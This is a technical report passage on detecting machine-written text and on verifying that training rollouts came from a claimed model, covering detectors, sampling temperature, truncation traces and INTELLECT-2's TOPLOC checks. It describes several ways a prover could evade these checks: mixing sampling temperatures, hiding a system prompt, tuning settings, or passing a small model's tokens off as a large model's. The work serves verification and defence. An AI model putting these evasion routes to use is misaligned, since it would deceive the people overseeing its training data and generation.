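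Bao and colleagues point out that the numerator is the sum of two old baselines, log-likelihood and entropy, and they did not expect the sum to work so well. Averaged over the five models and three kinds of text, log-likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.868, entropy alone was no better than guessing at 0.505, and the sum reached 0.989. Adding the entropy helps by removing variation that comes from the context. On news articles written by ChatGPT, it reduced the standard deviation of the per-token score from 2.19 for log-probability alone to 1.63.

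### Why machine text scored above zero

By the earlier derivation, a model's own text, sampled at temperature 1, should have a mean score of zero. But Bao and colleagues report that machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human-written ones close to 0. Several features of their experiments raise the scores of chat-model text.

One is temperature, because the ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages were sampled at 0.8, which favours likely tokens. In the three-token model, this lowers the average surprisal by 0.11 nats per token, enough to produce a Fast-DetectGPT score of 3 after about 360 tokens.

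Another is that different models did the scoring. GPT-Neo-2.7B scored the chat-model passages and GPT-J proposed the alternatives. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, a follow-up to AdaDetectGPT, that the score centres on zero for text drawn from the reference model, which here is GPT-J. A score of 3 for a ChatGPT passage therefore means that its tokens were more probable under GPT-Neo than tokens drawn from GPT-J would be on average. Bao and colleagues suspect that chat training also contributes, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback may skew a model towards high-probability tokens. They do not state which scorer and sampling settings produced the figure of 3, so the contribution of each cause cannot be determined.

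Scores for human text shift as well. When a model scores its own temperature-1 text, the scores centre on zero, so an AUROC close to 1 is possible only if most human passages score below zero. A Fast-DetectGPT score near zero suggests a human author when GPT-Neo scores ChatGPT's text. When a checkpoint is used to detect its own output, the same score suggests that the checkpoint wrote the text, so a verifier who copied a published threshold could reach the wrong conclusion.

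### Binoculars: perplexity divided by cross-perplexity

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use a ratio where Fast-DetectGPT uses a difference. The numerator is the passage's log-perplexity, which is its average surprisal under one model. The denominator, the log of the cross-perplexity, is the surprisal that this model would assign on average to tokens chosen by a second model reading the same passage:

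$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p_t(x_t)}{-\sum_t\sum_y r_t(y)\ln p_t(y)}.$$

In the main experiments $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and $r$ is Falcon-7B, the model it was tuned from. The two must share a vocabulary. Human writing scores about 1 on average, and the detector flags anything below 0.901 as machine-written.

If one model plays both parts, the denominator becomes the total entropy and the ratio reduces to

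$$B = 1 + z\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}{\sum_t H_t}.$$

The Binoculars score then contains the same information as the standardised score, but in different units, which matters for long texts. In the three-token model, a standardised score of −3 corresponds to a ratio of 0.74 after 100 tokens and 0.97 after 10,000. A fixed threshold on the ratio therefore works like a tolerance in nats per token.

Under the formula, a model's own temperature-1 text also has a ratio of about 1, which is what Hans and colleagues found for human writing. With the published pair, raw samples from Falcon-7B should have this ratio too, because the numerator and denominator have the same expected value. The detector succeeds largely because deployed chat models produce more predictable text than raw sampling does. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*,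 found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT fail when the temperature rises above 1.

Predictable human text causes the opposite error. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold. The US Constitution scored lowest, at 0.76. The researchers consider this consistent behaviour for a detector of text that a model would be likely to produce, and note that it could even be useful against plagiarism.

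### Detection rates and the 2026 guarantees

AUROC averages over all thresholds, and Hans and colleagues argue that a detector can have an excellent AUROC but still perform badly at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. So the table gives the share of machine texts caught at a stated false-positive rate. It omits DetectGPT because Mitchell and colleagues reported mainly AUROC.

| Source and detector | Generator | Scoring model | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
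|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT | ChatGPT, stories | GPT-Neo-2.7B, with GPT-J as reference | 1% | 87% |
| Bao and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-4, stories | GPT-Neo-2.7B, with GPT-J as reference | under 10% | 89% |
| Hans and colleagues, Binoculars | ChatGPT, news, stories and essays | Falcon-7B-Instruct, with Falcon-7B as reference | 0.01% | over 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 detector | GPT-4, mixed texts | A language model fine-tuned for detection | 0.7% | 45% |
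| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 detector | GPT-4, mixed texts | A language model fine-tuned for detection | 5% | 78% |

The rows come from tests on different texts, so comparing them doesn't show which detector is better. Some of the rates are also rough because the samples were small. For each chat model and kind of text, Bao and colleagues generated 150 passages and matched them with 150 human ones, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent corresponds to one or two human-written stories.

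RAID, a public benchmark that includes several sampling methods and deliberate attempts at evasion, gives a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten detectors on it. Their own had an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.875 for Binoculars, 0.862 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.831 for plain likelihood. AdaDetectGPT, whose fitted transformation can in principle detect the two-token writer, scored only 0.688. Fitting a detector to particular examples of human writing can evidently make it perform worse on different texts.

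The new detector keeps the structure of the standardised score but replaces the log-probability with a learned function of the current token and everything before it. Zhou and colleagues trained that function on human texts from eight fields, such as law, medicine and news, and on text by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their treatment of errors is more relevant to a verifier than the function itself. They can derive the rate of missed detections from theory, because the terms in the numerator average zero when the text comes from the model. Nobody has a comparable formula for how people write, so they measure the false-positive rate on a reference set of $m$ human texts. A new passage $x$ with score $S(x)$ receives the p-value

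$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : S(x_j) > S(x)\}}{1+m},$$

which is roughly the share of human reference texts that look more machine-like than the passage does. If this is at most 1 per cent, the detector flags the passage at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

A verifier could adapt this directly by scoring a reference set of known external texts under the same checkpoint and counting how many score at least as close to zero as the sample. With $m$ reference texts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+m)$, so a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 reference texts.

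The reference texts also have to resemble the text the prover says it bought. Zhou and colleagues found that scores vary widely between fields, so they keep a separate reference set for each field and use the most cautious of the eight p-values when the field is unknown. On RAID, a nominal error rate of 10 per cent was 12.7 per cent in practice. The problem is larger for training data, because the reference set would need to include text by other language models as well as by people.

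### This model or any other writer

A verifier has some advantages that the designers of these detectors lacked. It has the suspected generator, or a checkpoint very close to it, while a teacher checking an essay has to use a substitute model. In Bao and colleagues' tests, scoring text from all five models with GPT-Neo instead of the true generator lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.874 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.989 to 0.968. The verifier may also have the prompts, and it can combine thousands of samples from one segment of training into a single verdict.

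A verifier has the harder task of separating one model's text from all other text, which now includes a great deal of machine writing. Developers often train on answers from someone else's model, and a detector of machine text will flag those answers even though they are external data. Hans and colleagues present it as a strength that a single pair of Falcon models can recognise the output of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama, but this breadth is a defect for a verifier, which needs to know whether the text came from one particular model.

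Flagging only a band of scores around zero, as in the earlier examples, partly solves this problem. Published detectors instead flag everything on the predictable side of a threshold. Suppose GPT-Neo were the model in training and a prover had bought ChatGPT answers that score 3 on Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo in both roles. A published detector would flag those answers, while flagging only the band would correctly clear them.

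However, the prover's own model run at a temperature of 0.8 could get the same score as another company's chat model, and no threshold on this score can separate the two. Scoring the samples under several models might help. Bao and colleagues suggest that the candidate that best fits a passage could be its source, but they did not test this. A verifier could include the preceding checkpoint among the candidates, along with public models that a data seller might have used, though the true source could still be missing from the list.

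### When the prompt is missing

Detectors of machine text normally score an answer without its prompt, which can make machine writing look human. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was unsurprising given the prompt, but few texts combine capybaras with astronomy, and without the prompt Falcon's perplexity for the passage was well above the average for human writing. DetectGPT misclassified it as human, while Binoculars gave it a score of 0.73 and correctly classified it as machine-generated.

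When a checkpoint scores its own text without the prompt, the earlier formula for a mismatched writer applies, with the prompted model as the writer. The score can move in either direction. Suppose the three-token model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without a prompt, and a prompt changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the model writes a hundred tokens with the prompt and scores them without it, the score averages 8.9 standard deviations above zero, slightly further out than for the uniform writer in the earlier table. If the prompt instead makes the most likely token nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the average is −5.3. Both averages are zero when the prompt is included in scoring.

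How long the distortion lasts depends on what the prompt contributes. Hans and colleagues mention the prompt "1, 2, 3," and the completion "4, 5, 6". Without the prompt, the model gives the opening "4" a low probability, but after "4, 5," it can easily predict what comes next. For prompts that only set a topic, a verifier could leave out the first sentence or two and lose little. This will not work for a translation, because each sentence of the output depends on a new sentence of the source.

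Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the entropy and Binoculars divides by the cross-perplexity. Both corrections remove part of the problem because they adjust to the preceding words. Dr. Cosmos is only one example, though, and in it an unrelated pair of models scores a chat model's text. Dubois and colleagues removed the prompts from all their generated texts, and at ordinary settings the detectors still separated most of those texts from human writing. That is encouraging for a coarse comparison between machine and human text, but a test that depends on a score close to zero can tolerate much less error.

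A verifier who suspects that the prover left out a system prompt to disguise its rollouts could try the system prompts it finds in the prover's software. If one of them moves the scores of thousands of samples from far above zero to almost exactly zero, the change is hard to explain by chance. A match found by trying many prompts on a single short sample would be much weaker evidence, because each attempt is another opportunity for a false positive.

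### The limit on any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every detector, whatever score it uses. It depends on the total variation distance between two sources of text, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of true positives can exceed the share of false positives by at most the total variation distance. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

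$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

If the distance between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68. Catching 90 per cent of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent requires a distance of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that reliable detection will become harder as models get better at imitating human writing. As evidence, they estimated the distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, using a simplified vocabulary of five symbols, and found that it shrank as the models grew. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the trend is so simple, since DetectGPT still did well on the largest models they could test.

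The theorem holds for any two sources, so whether machine text is converging on human writing matters less to a verifier than the distance between the checkpoint's distribution and that of the external data's source. That distance is exactly zero if a developer starts fine-tuning a public model and a data seller has sampled its product from the same public model with the same prompts and settings. At the first checkpoint, the developer's samples and the seller's data then have identical distributions, and no analysis of the text can show which of them generated it.

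Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many texts from one source, such as all the posts of a single social media account. If $n$ texts are independent and all come from either $P$ or $Q$, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast:

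$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\otimes n}, Q^{\otimes n}) = 1 - e^{-nI_c + o(n)}.$$

The constant $I_c$, called the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the two sources differ at all. For sources at a small distance $\delta$, reaching an AUROC of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of texts of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a single text cannot give an AUROC above 0.6, but about 460 texts should be enough for 0.99, to within a constant factor. A verifier would score 4.9 million tokens from one segment of the GPT-2 run, which makes nearly 10,000 samples of 500 tokens each. By the same rough formula, that would be enough for an AUROC of 0.99 even with $\delta$ of about 0.02.

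The test is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of samples. But the result describes the best possible detector, which compares the probability of the texts under both sources and picks the source that gives the higher one. The verifier can calculate the probability only under the checkpoint, because "any other writer" does not specify a probability distribution.

The two-token writer shows how large the loss of power can be. The model has only a 0.003 per cent chance of avoiding the third token for 100 tokens in a row, so the total variation distance between the model's and the writer's distributions over 100-token texts is above 0.999. A detector designed to tell the two apart would almost never be wrong, but the standardised score does not detect the difference. If the prover names its supplier, the verifier can recover some of the lost power by fitting a model to other text from that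 supplier and comparing the probabilities that the two models give the training samples.

When the average surprisal does differ, pooling samples works well. The verifier adds up the excess surprisal of all the samples and divides by the square root of their total variance. For samples of similar length, an average score of 0.2, too small to detect in a single sample, becomes 3 after 225 samples. This assumes, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in their basic result, that all the samples come from one source. If a training set mixes a few rollouts with a large amount of purchased text, the pooled score mostly reflects the purchased text.

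Pooling also magnifies the effect of small weight changes since the checkpoint, so the verifier needs to know how large a gap ordinary training would cause. It can measure this by re-running part of the segment, sampling text from the intermediate weights, and scoring it under the checkpoint.

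## One Llama model at 37 sampling settings: the effect of temperature

A checkpoint's own text has a standardised score near zero only if it was sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Developers often choose other settings. Dubois and colleagues ran one model at 37 settings to measure how much the choice matters.

They took 2,000 human-written English texts from 11 domains of RAID, along with the matching prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, generated 37 responses of up to 512 tokens to each prompt. One response used plain sampling at temperature 1. The other 36 came from trying six values each of temperature, a repetition penalty and four truncation methods. The repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Of the truncation methods, top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps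 the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. Typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy, and eta sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a cut-off that depends on the entropy.

Three detectors were then tested on separating these texts from the human ones. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each used Llama-3.2-3B and its chat version. The third was a classifier that Dubois and colleagues made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, on half of the texts. The table gives results for some of the settings, with perplexity measured under Llama-3.2-3B.

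| Text | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.3 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 38.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Top-k, $k = 50$ | 16.0 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
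| Top-k, $k = 1000$ | 73.7 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Whether Llama's own text was more predictable to it than human text depended on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0.5, its own text was far more predictable. At temperature 1, the human text was more predictable, and at 1.1 the model's text had more than 40 times the perplexity of the human text. A verifier that searched a training set for low surprisal would therefore find rollouts sampled at 0.5, but would pick out the human texts if the rollouts were sampled at 1.0.

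Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains why the text can deteriorate so quickly. The many implausible tokens in a vocabulary might together hold 3 per cent of the probability, so over 500 tokens the model is almost certain to draw at least one. It then has to continue from that token, which makes the rest of the text worse. A higher temperature makes these tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.2, Llama's abstract for a paper on image segmentation soon broke down into fragments of code and invented words. At 0.5, it repeated whole sentences.

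Some of the perplexities look erratic. For example, perplexity is higher at $k = 50$ than at $k = 75$, where it is 9.6, although the smaller $k$ allows only likelier tokens. A few extreme texts probably dominate some of the averages, but the differences between temperatures are much too large for this to explain.

The standardised score removes part of the effect, because the entropy also rises when a text goes off the rails. At temperature 1 it should still centre on zero, even with a perplexity of 38. At other temperatures it moves in a predictable direction. If $E_T$ is the expected surprisal, under the original probabilities, of a token drawn at temperature $T$, then

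$$\frac{dE_T}{dT} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_T(s)}{T^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_T(s)$ is the variance of the surprisal at that temperature. This is never negative, so raising the temperature always raises the expected score and lowering it has the opposite effect. Close to temperature 1, the score is roughly

$$z \approx (T-1)\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t V_t}.$$

In the three-token model, sampling at 1.1 gives an average score of about 0.7 after 100 tokens and 7 after 10,000.

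### Reversed rankings and a second threshold

Binoculars' AUROC of 0.02 at temperature 1.1 means that it ranked the human text as more machine-like in 98 per cent of random pairs of one human and one machine text. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.98, but the user would have to know to reverse it. *DetectLLM* (2023) had already found something similar with a cruder detector based on entropy alone. At low temperatures, that detector worked better under the assumption that machine text has lower entropy than human text, which is the opposite of the usual assumption.

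A verifier usually won't know whether machine text will score above or below human text, but it can set a threshold on each side and flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. Dubois and colleagues suggest this for Binoculars under a repetition penalty of 1.05, where the machine texts scored above the human ones. This raises the false-positive rate, because human texts with unusually high scores are now flagged too.

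It also leaves a gap at temperatures near 1. Binoculars' AUROC falls from 0.94 at temperature 0.9 to 0.02 at 1.1, so at some temperature in between it must be 0.5, where ranking by score in either direction does no better than chance. A verifier could cover temperature 1 by flagging standardised scores near zero, as before, but if it also flags scores far from zero on both sides, it will clear few external texts.

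Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed between 0.32 and 0.52 for the first five repetition penalties, often close to guessing. Dubois and colleagues' histograms for a penalty of 1.05 show that the scores of human and machine texts overlap completely. This rules out a useful pattern that an AUROC of 0.5 can miss, such as machine texts scoring at both extremes with human texts between them. A verifier who suspected a repetition penalty could apply the same penalty to the checkpoint's probabilities before scoring. If the guess were right, the scores of self-generated text would centre on zero again.

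The trained classifier's accuracy also depended on the settings. After training on temperatures below 1, it classified only 63 per cent of texts correctly at temperatures above 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95 per cent on every setting. But when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, accuracy fell to 72 per cent on average. They concluded that the classifier was mostly overfitting to the human texts it had trained on. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), temperature also affected detection. Raising it made a detector classify as human 86 of 100 samples that it had previously identified as machine-written, though very high temperatures made the text look machine-written again.

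### What may differ in other models

The drop in AUROC near temperature 1 contrasts with the near-perfect results that earlier papers reported at that temperature. The likely reason, according to *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026), is that a widely used Hugging Face library sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens by default. *DMAP* reports that this top-k truncation affected the data in most of the leading detection papers, including DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RAID, although the papers described the texts as plain samples.

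Kempton and colleagues repeated the experiments on three newer base models and used a different model for scoring. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.92 with $k = 50$, but between 0.20 and 0.38 with plain sampling. The high AUROCs in the earlier papers are therefore weak evidence that human writing scores far from a model's plain samples. Dubois and colleagues used the same library, but their plain samples and $k = 50$ samples differ greatly in perplexity, which suggests that they turned off the library's default of $k = 50$ for the plain samples.

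Llama-3.2-3B is also a small base model, trained only to continue text. Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning often narrows a model's distribution. The model may then assign higher likelihood to its plain samples than to human writing, and a temperature of 1.1 may do much less damage. Kempton and colleagues saw a similar difference when they scored text from two versions of Mistral 7B with OPT-125m, a much smaller model. The base version's text had low likelihood under OPT, while the instruction-tuned version's had unusually high likelihood.

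The zero point for temperature-1 text doesn't depend on whether the model is large, small or fine-tuned. But a narrower distribution has a smaller $V_t$, so the same change in temperature moves the standardised score less, and a verifier would need longer samples to detect the change.

### Estimating the temperature from the text

Instead of assuming a temperature, the verifier can estimate it. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces the checkpoint's probabilities $p_t(y)$ with

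$$q_t(y) = \frac{p_t(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')^{1/T}}.$$

It is easier to work with $\beta = 1/T$. The log-probability of the whole text $x$ at that temperature is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \sum_t \Big[\beta \ln p_t(x_t) - \ln \sum_y p_t(y)^{\beta}\Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the temperature that makes the observed text most probable. To find it, differentiate with respect to $\beta$. The first term gives the log-probability of the actual token, and the second gives the average log-probability of a token drawn from $q_t$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

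$$\sum_t \ln p_t(x_t) = \sum_t \sum_y q_t(y) \ln p_t(y).$$

The estimated temperature is the one at which the observed total log-probability equals the total expected under the tempered distribution. At most one temperature satisfies this condition, because the second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus a sum of variances. In the three-token model, a text with an average surprisal of 0.69 nats has an estimated temperature of 0.8.

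*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) derives the same condition using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant, which cancels.

When the estimate is exactly 1, total surprisal equals total entropy, so the standardised score is zero. The score is positive when the estimate is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. The estimate therefore contains much the same information as the score, but the verifier can also use it to choose which setting to test next. For text sampled near temperature 1, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}$. In the three-token model, this is 0.14 for 100 tokens and 0.014 for 10,000.

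Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Granite families and on DeepSeek's distilled models. Each model generated ten 200-token texts at every temperature from almost 0 to 2.4, in steps of 0.1, without truncation. When the method used a model to estimate the temperature of that model's own text, the estimate was usually close to the true value in the middle of the range.

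It was systematically wrong at both very low and high temperatures. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the text can't be used to distinguish them. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at high temperatures. Rollouts sampled at temperature zero are still easy to recognise, because every token is the checkpoint's top choice, apart from small numerical differences.

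Temperature estimates were often poor when they were made with a model other than the one that generated the text. They were reasonably accurate when the two models came from the same family, but for some other pairs they had almost no relation to the true temperature. This is less of a problem for a verifier who has the preceding checkpoint.

### Why the fit matters more than the estimate

Mikhaylovskiy used Qwen3 14B to estimate a temperature for human writing, using 300 texts from each of nine datasets. The averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news, with poetry at 1.01 and film reviews at 1.02. Averages near 1 are expected from a model trained to match the probabilities of human text, but they are a serious problem for the likelihood test, because an estimate near 1 means a standardised score near zero. On average, these poems would look like plain samples from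 Qwen. Individual poems varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.10, though some of this is estimation error.

Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, came to a similar result from another direction. Their detector compares a text's probability at a temperature $\tau$ with its probability at temperature 1, using the ratio

$$\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \Big(\frac1\tau - 1\Big)\sum_t \ln p_t(x_t) - \sum_t \ln \sum_y p_t(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

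A positive value favours the tempered model. Five models generated 50-token texts at temperature 0.8, and each model then scored its own texts and human ones. TempTest reached an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT with one model in both roles. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the averages were 0.89 and 0.86. TempTest still worked well when the assumed temperature was wrong.

These results are encouraging for rollouts sampled at temperature 0.8. But Kempton and colleagues found that TempTest separates such text from human writing because human writing looks more like text sampled at temperature 1, a resemblance they could not explain theoretically. The test would lose that advantage on rollouts sampled at temperature 1, so the verifier would have to use more than the average to detect them.

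Low average surprisal is weak evidence that the model generated a text, because many kinds of external writing have it too. An estimated temperature is also weak evidence by itself, since nearly every text has a best-fitting temperature. A good fit at that temperature is less likely to happen by chance, because the model's first, second and unlikely choices must all appear about as often as the checkpoint predicts, both where it is confident and where it isn't.

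DMAP can test this. At each position, it divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, starting with the most likely token, and makes each segment as long as the token's probability. It then picks a random point in the segment of the token that appeared. If the text was sampled from those probabilities, the points are independent and uniformly distributed along the line. This also holds for tempered or truncated sampling, provided the verifier uses the adjusted probabilities.

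A chi-squared test measures how uneven the points are. In the three-token model, the tokens occupy the segments 0 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The two-token writer, whose average surprisal matched the model's almost perfectly, leaves the last tenth of the line empty. A typical 100-token text from this writer contains 64.5 first tokens, 35.5 second tokens and no third tokens, while the model would be expected to produce 70, 20 and 10. The statistic is

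$$\frac{(64.5-70)^2}{70} + \frac{(35.5-20)^2}{20} + \frac{(0-10)^2}{10} = 22.4,$$

which the model's own text would exceed about once in 75,000 samples.

Real models have much larger vocabularies, so Kempton and colleagues divided the line into equal bins, about 27 for 10,000 tokens. They generated text with Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether it could be a plain sample from Mistral 7B. If it were, the probability of a result this uneven after 10,000 tokens would be below $10^{-10}$. They did not repeat this test with a freely fitted temperature, which would let Mistral fit the text more closely, but adjusting one number cannot generally correct 27 separate proportions.

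Positions where the next token is nearly certain provide little information for the test. When Kempton and colleagues plotted only positions with entropy below 0.5, the plot was almost flat, even though they had scored the text with the wrong model. Worked solutions to mathematics problems may contain long stretches of such positions, so a verifier would benefit from giving more weight to uncertain ones.

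Fitting a temperature also helps with drift between checkpoints. The slightly trained model in the first table used the probabilities 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Sampling the original model at the best-fitting temperature, 0.86, gives almost the same probabilities (0.749, 0.174 and 0.078). A chi-squared test would need tens of thousands of tokens to tell them apart. Training that only sharpens the model would therefore look like a lower sampling temperature, and the verifier would be less likely to clear genuine rollouts by mistake. A temperature change would not match the effect of training on new facts or a new format as closely.

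### The trace that truncation leaves

Truncated sampling leaves a more obvious sign, because it never draws a token outside the allowed set. If a prover used top-k sampling with $k = 20$, every token in its rollouts should be among the model's 20 most likely choices at its position. Externally written text has no such restriction and will eventually include a token outside the top 20.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3 as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. In the three-token model, a temperature of 0.6 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.860, 0.107 and 0.034. The first two then add up to about 0.97, which exceeds 0.95, so top-p removes the third token. At temperature 1 they add up to only 0.9, so the third token would stay.

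A 100-token rollout at these settings will contain no third tokens, and its standardised score will average about −4.4. Suppose an external writer uses the third token 3 per cent of the time. The chance that it never appears is

$$0.97^{100} = 4.8\%$$

for a text of 100 tokens, and about two in ten million for 500 tokens. Even if only 1 per cent of the writer's tokens fell outside the set, a 500-token text would contain none of them less than 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the tokens are independent. In real writing, unusual words may come in clusters, which makes long runs without them more common.

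This trace is visible in the DMAP plots. For OPT-125m's own text at top-p 0.8, the points were evenly spread up to 0.8 and then dropped sharply. Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ produced a more gradual decline, because the 50 most likely tokens' share of the probability varies with context. Human text also contained too few of the tokens in OPT's bottom 5 per cent, though the effect was much weaker when Kempton and colleagues scored the text with newer models. A slight shortage of unlikely tokens therefore doesn't prove truncation, but a sharp drop is much harder to explain any other way.

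Once the verifier has found the edge, it can remove the excluded tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities and recalculate the standardised score. Self-generated text should then score near zero. In the Qwen3 example, the score would move from −4.4 to about 0 with the right settings.

In a real training run, the edge of the set will be slightly blurred. A token that ranked 20th when the software drew it might rank 22nd under the preceding checkpoint, and rounding differences can have the same effect. The verifier should therefore check how many tokens fall outside the set and how far outside they are. A few just outside are compatible with truncation, but tokens ranked in the thousands would need another explanation, such as editing.

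### When the settings are unknown

If the prover declares its sampling settings, the verifier can test them directly. Otherwise, it has to search for them. Top-k is the easiest to search for because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens. Top-p is harder because software conventionally applies temperature first, as Aboulalaâ notes, so the set of allowed tokens depends on both temperature and top-p.

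Each extra free setting makes external text more likely to fit. In the extreme case of the two-token writer, top-k sampling with $k = 2$ and a temperature of 2.1 would make the three-token model produce exactly the writer's proportions, 0.645 and 0.355. With both settings free, no test on the tokens could distinguish this external writer from the model. Such an exact match is much less likely with a real model, because the same two settings would have to fit thousands of different distributions. The verifier could estimate how often external text fits by running the same search on reference texts it knows to be external and checking how well the best settings fit them. A developer could also tune a different model's temperature until the average matches, though the verifier may still detect the difference from the rest of the distribution.

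The prover might also change the settings from one rollout to the next. If it generates half of its samples at temperature 0.8 and half at 1.2, the three-token model's tokens appear in the overall proportions 0.708, 0.194 and 0.098, very close to plain sampling. But when the verifier scores each sample separately, those at 0.8 average about −5 after 1,000 tokens and those at 1.2 average about +4. The verifier should therefore estimate each sample's temperature before pooling the samples.

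Changing the temperature within a sample is harder to detect, because every sample contains the same mixture. If the prover recorded the temperature at each token, it could reproduce the exact sampling distribution, but the verifier would have to guess the pattern. The prover still needs rollouts good enough for its grader to reward, which limits how far it can raise the temperature. Llama-3.2-3B was already producing nonsense at 1.2, though a post-trained model might tolerate higher temperatures.

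## INTELLECT-2 and Token-DiFR: checking that text came from the claimed model

Some reinforcement-learning projects already check whether a particular model wrote their training samples, because they collect rollouts from computers they don't control. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run of this kind. A trusted cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems, while outside contributors' machines generated the rollouts. Generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so a contributor could save money by sampling from a small model and passing off its output as the large model's.

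### The checks in INTELLECT-2

Each contributor had to send evidence of its computation along with the text. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, and the model calculates the next-token probabilities from the final layer's list. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) introduced a compact commitment to these activations. Once every 32 tokens, the contributor's software encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest final-layer activations in 258 bytes. A validator runs the finished text through the same model and compares its own activations with the commitment. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process the whole text in one pass.

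To allow for rounding, the main threshold is set so that up to 38 of the 128 values can differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on various chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while commitments from a different model had at least 125. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches.

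But a commitment only shows that the model processed the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could generate tokens with a small model, run them through the large one, and submit valid commitments. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than of how the text was produced. Such commitments could not show who wrote a training sample, because training on a purchased article also runs it through the model and produces the activations needed for a valid commitment.

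INTELLECT-2's validators therefore checked the tokens too. They required each rollout to reach the maximum length or finish with an end token that had a probability above 0.1 under the model. This rule was meant to stop contributors from cutting answers short to save computation. The validators also examined the probabilities that the large model gave to the chosen tokens. These probabilities cluster near 1 and thin out towards zero when the large model chose the tokens. If a smaller model chose them, a second peak appears near zero, because some of its choices are very unlikely under the large model.

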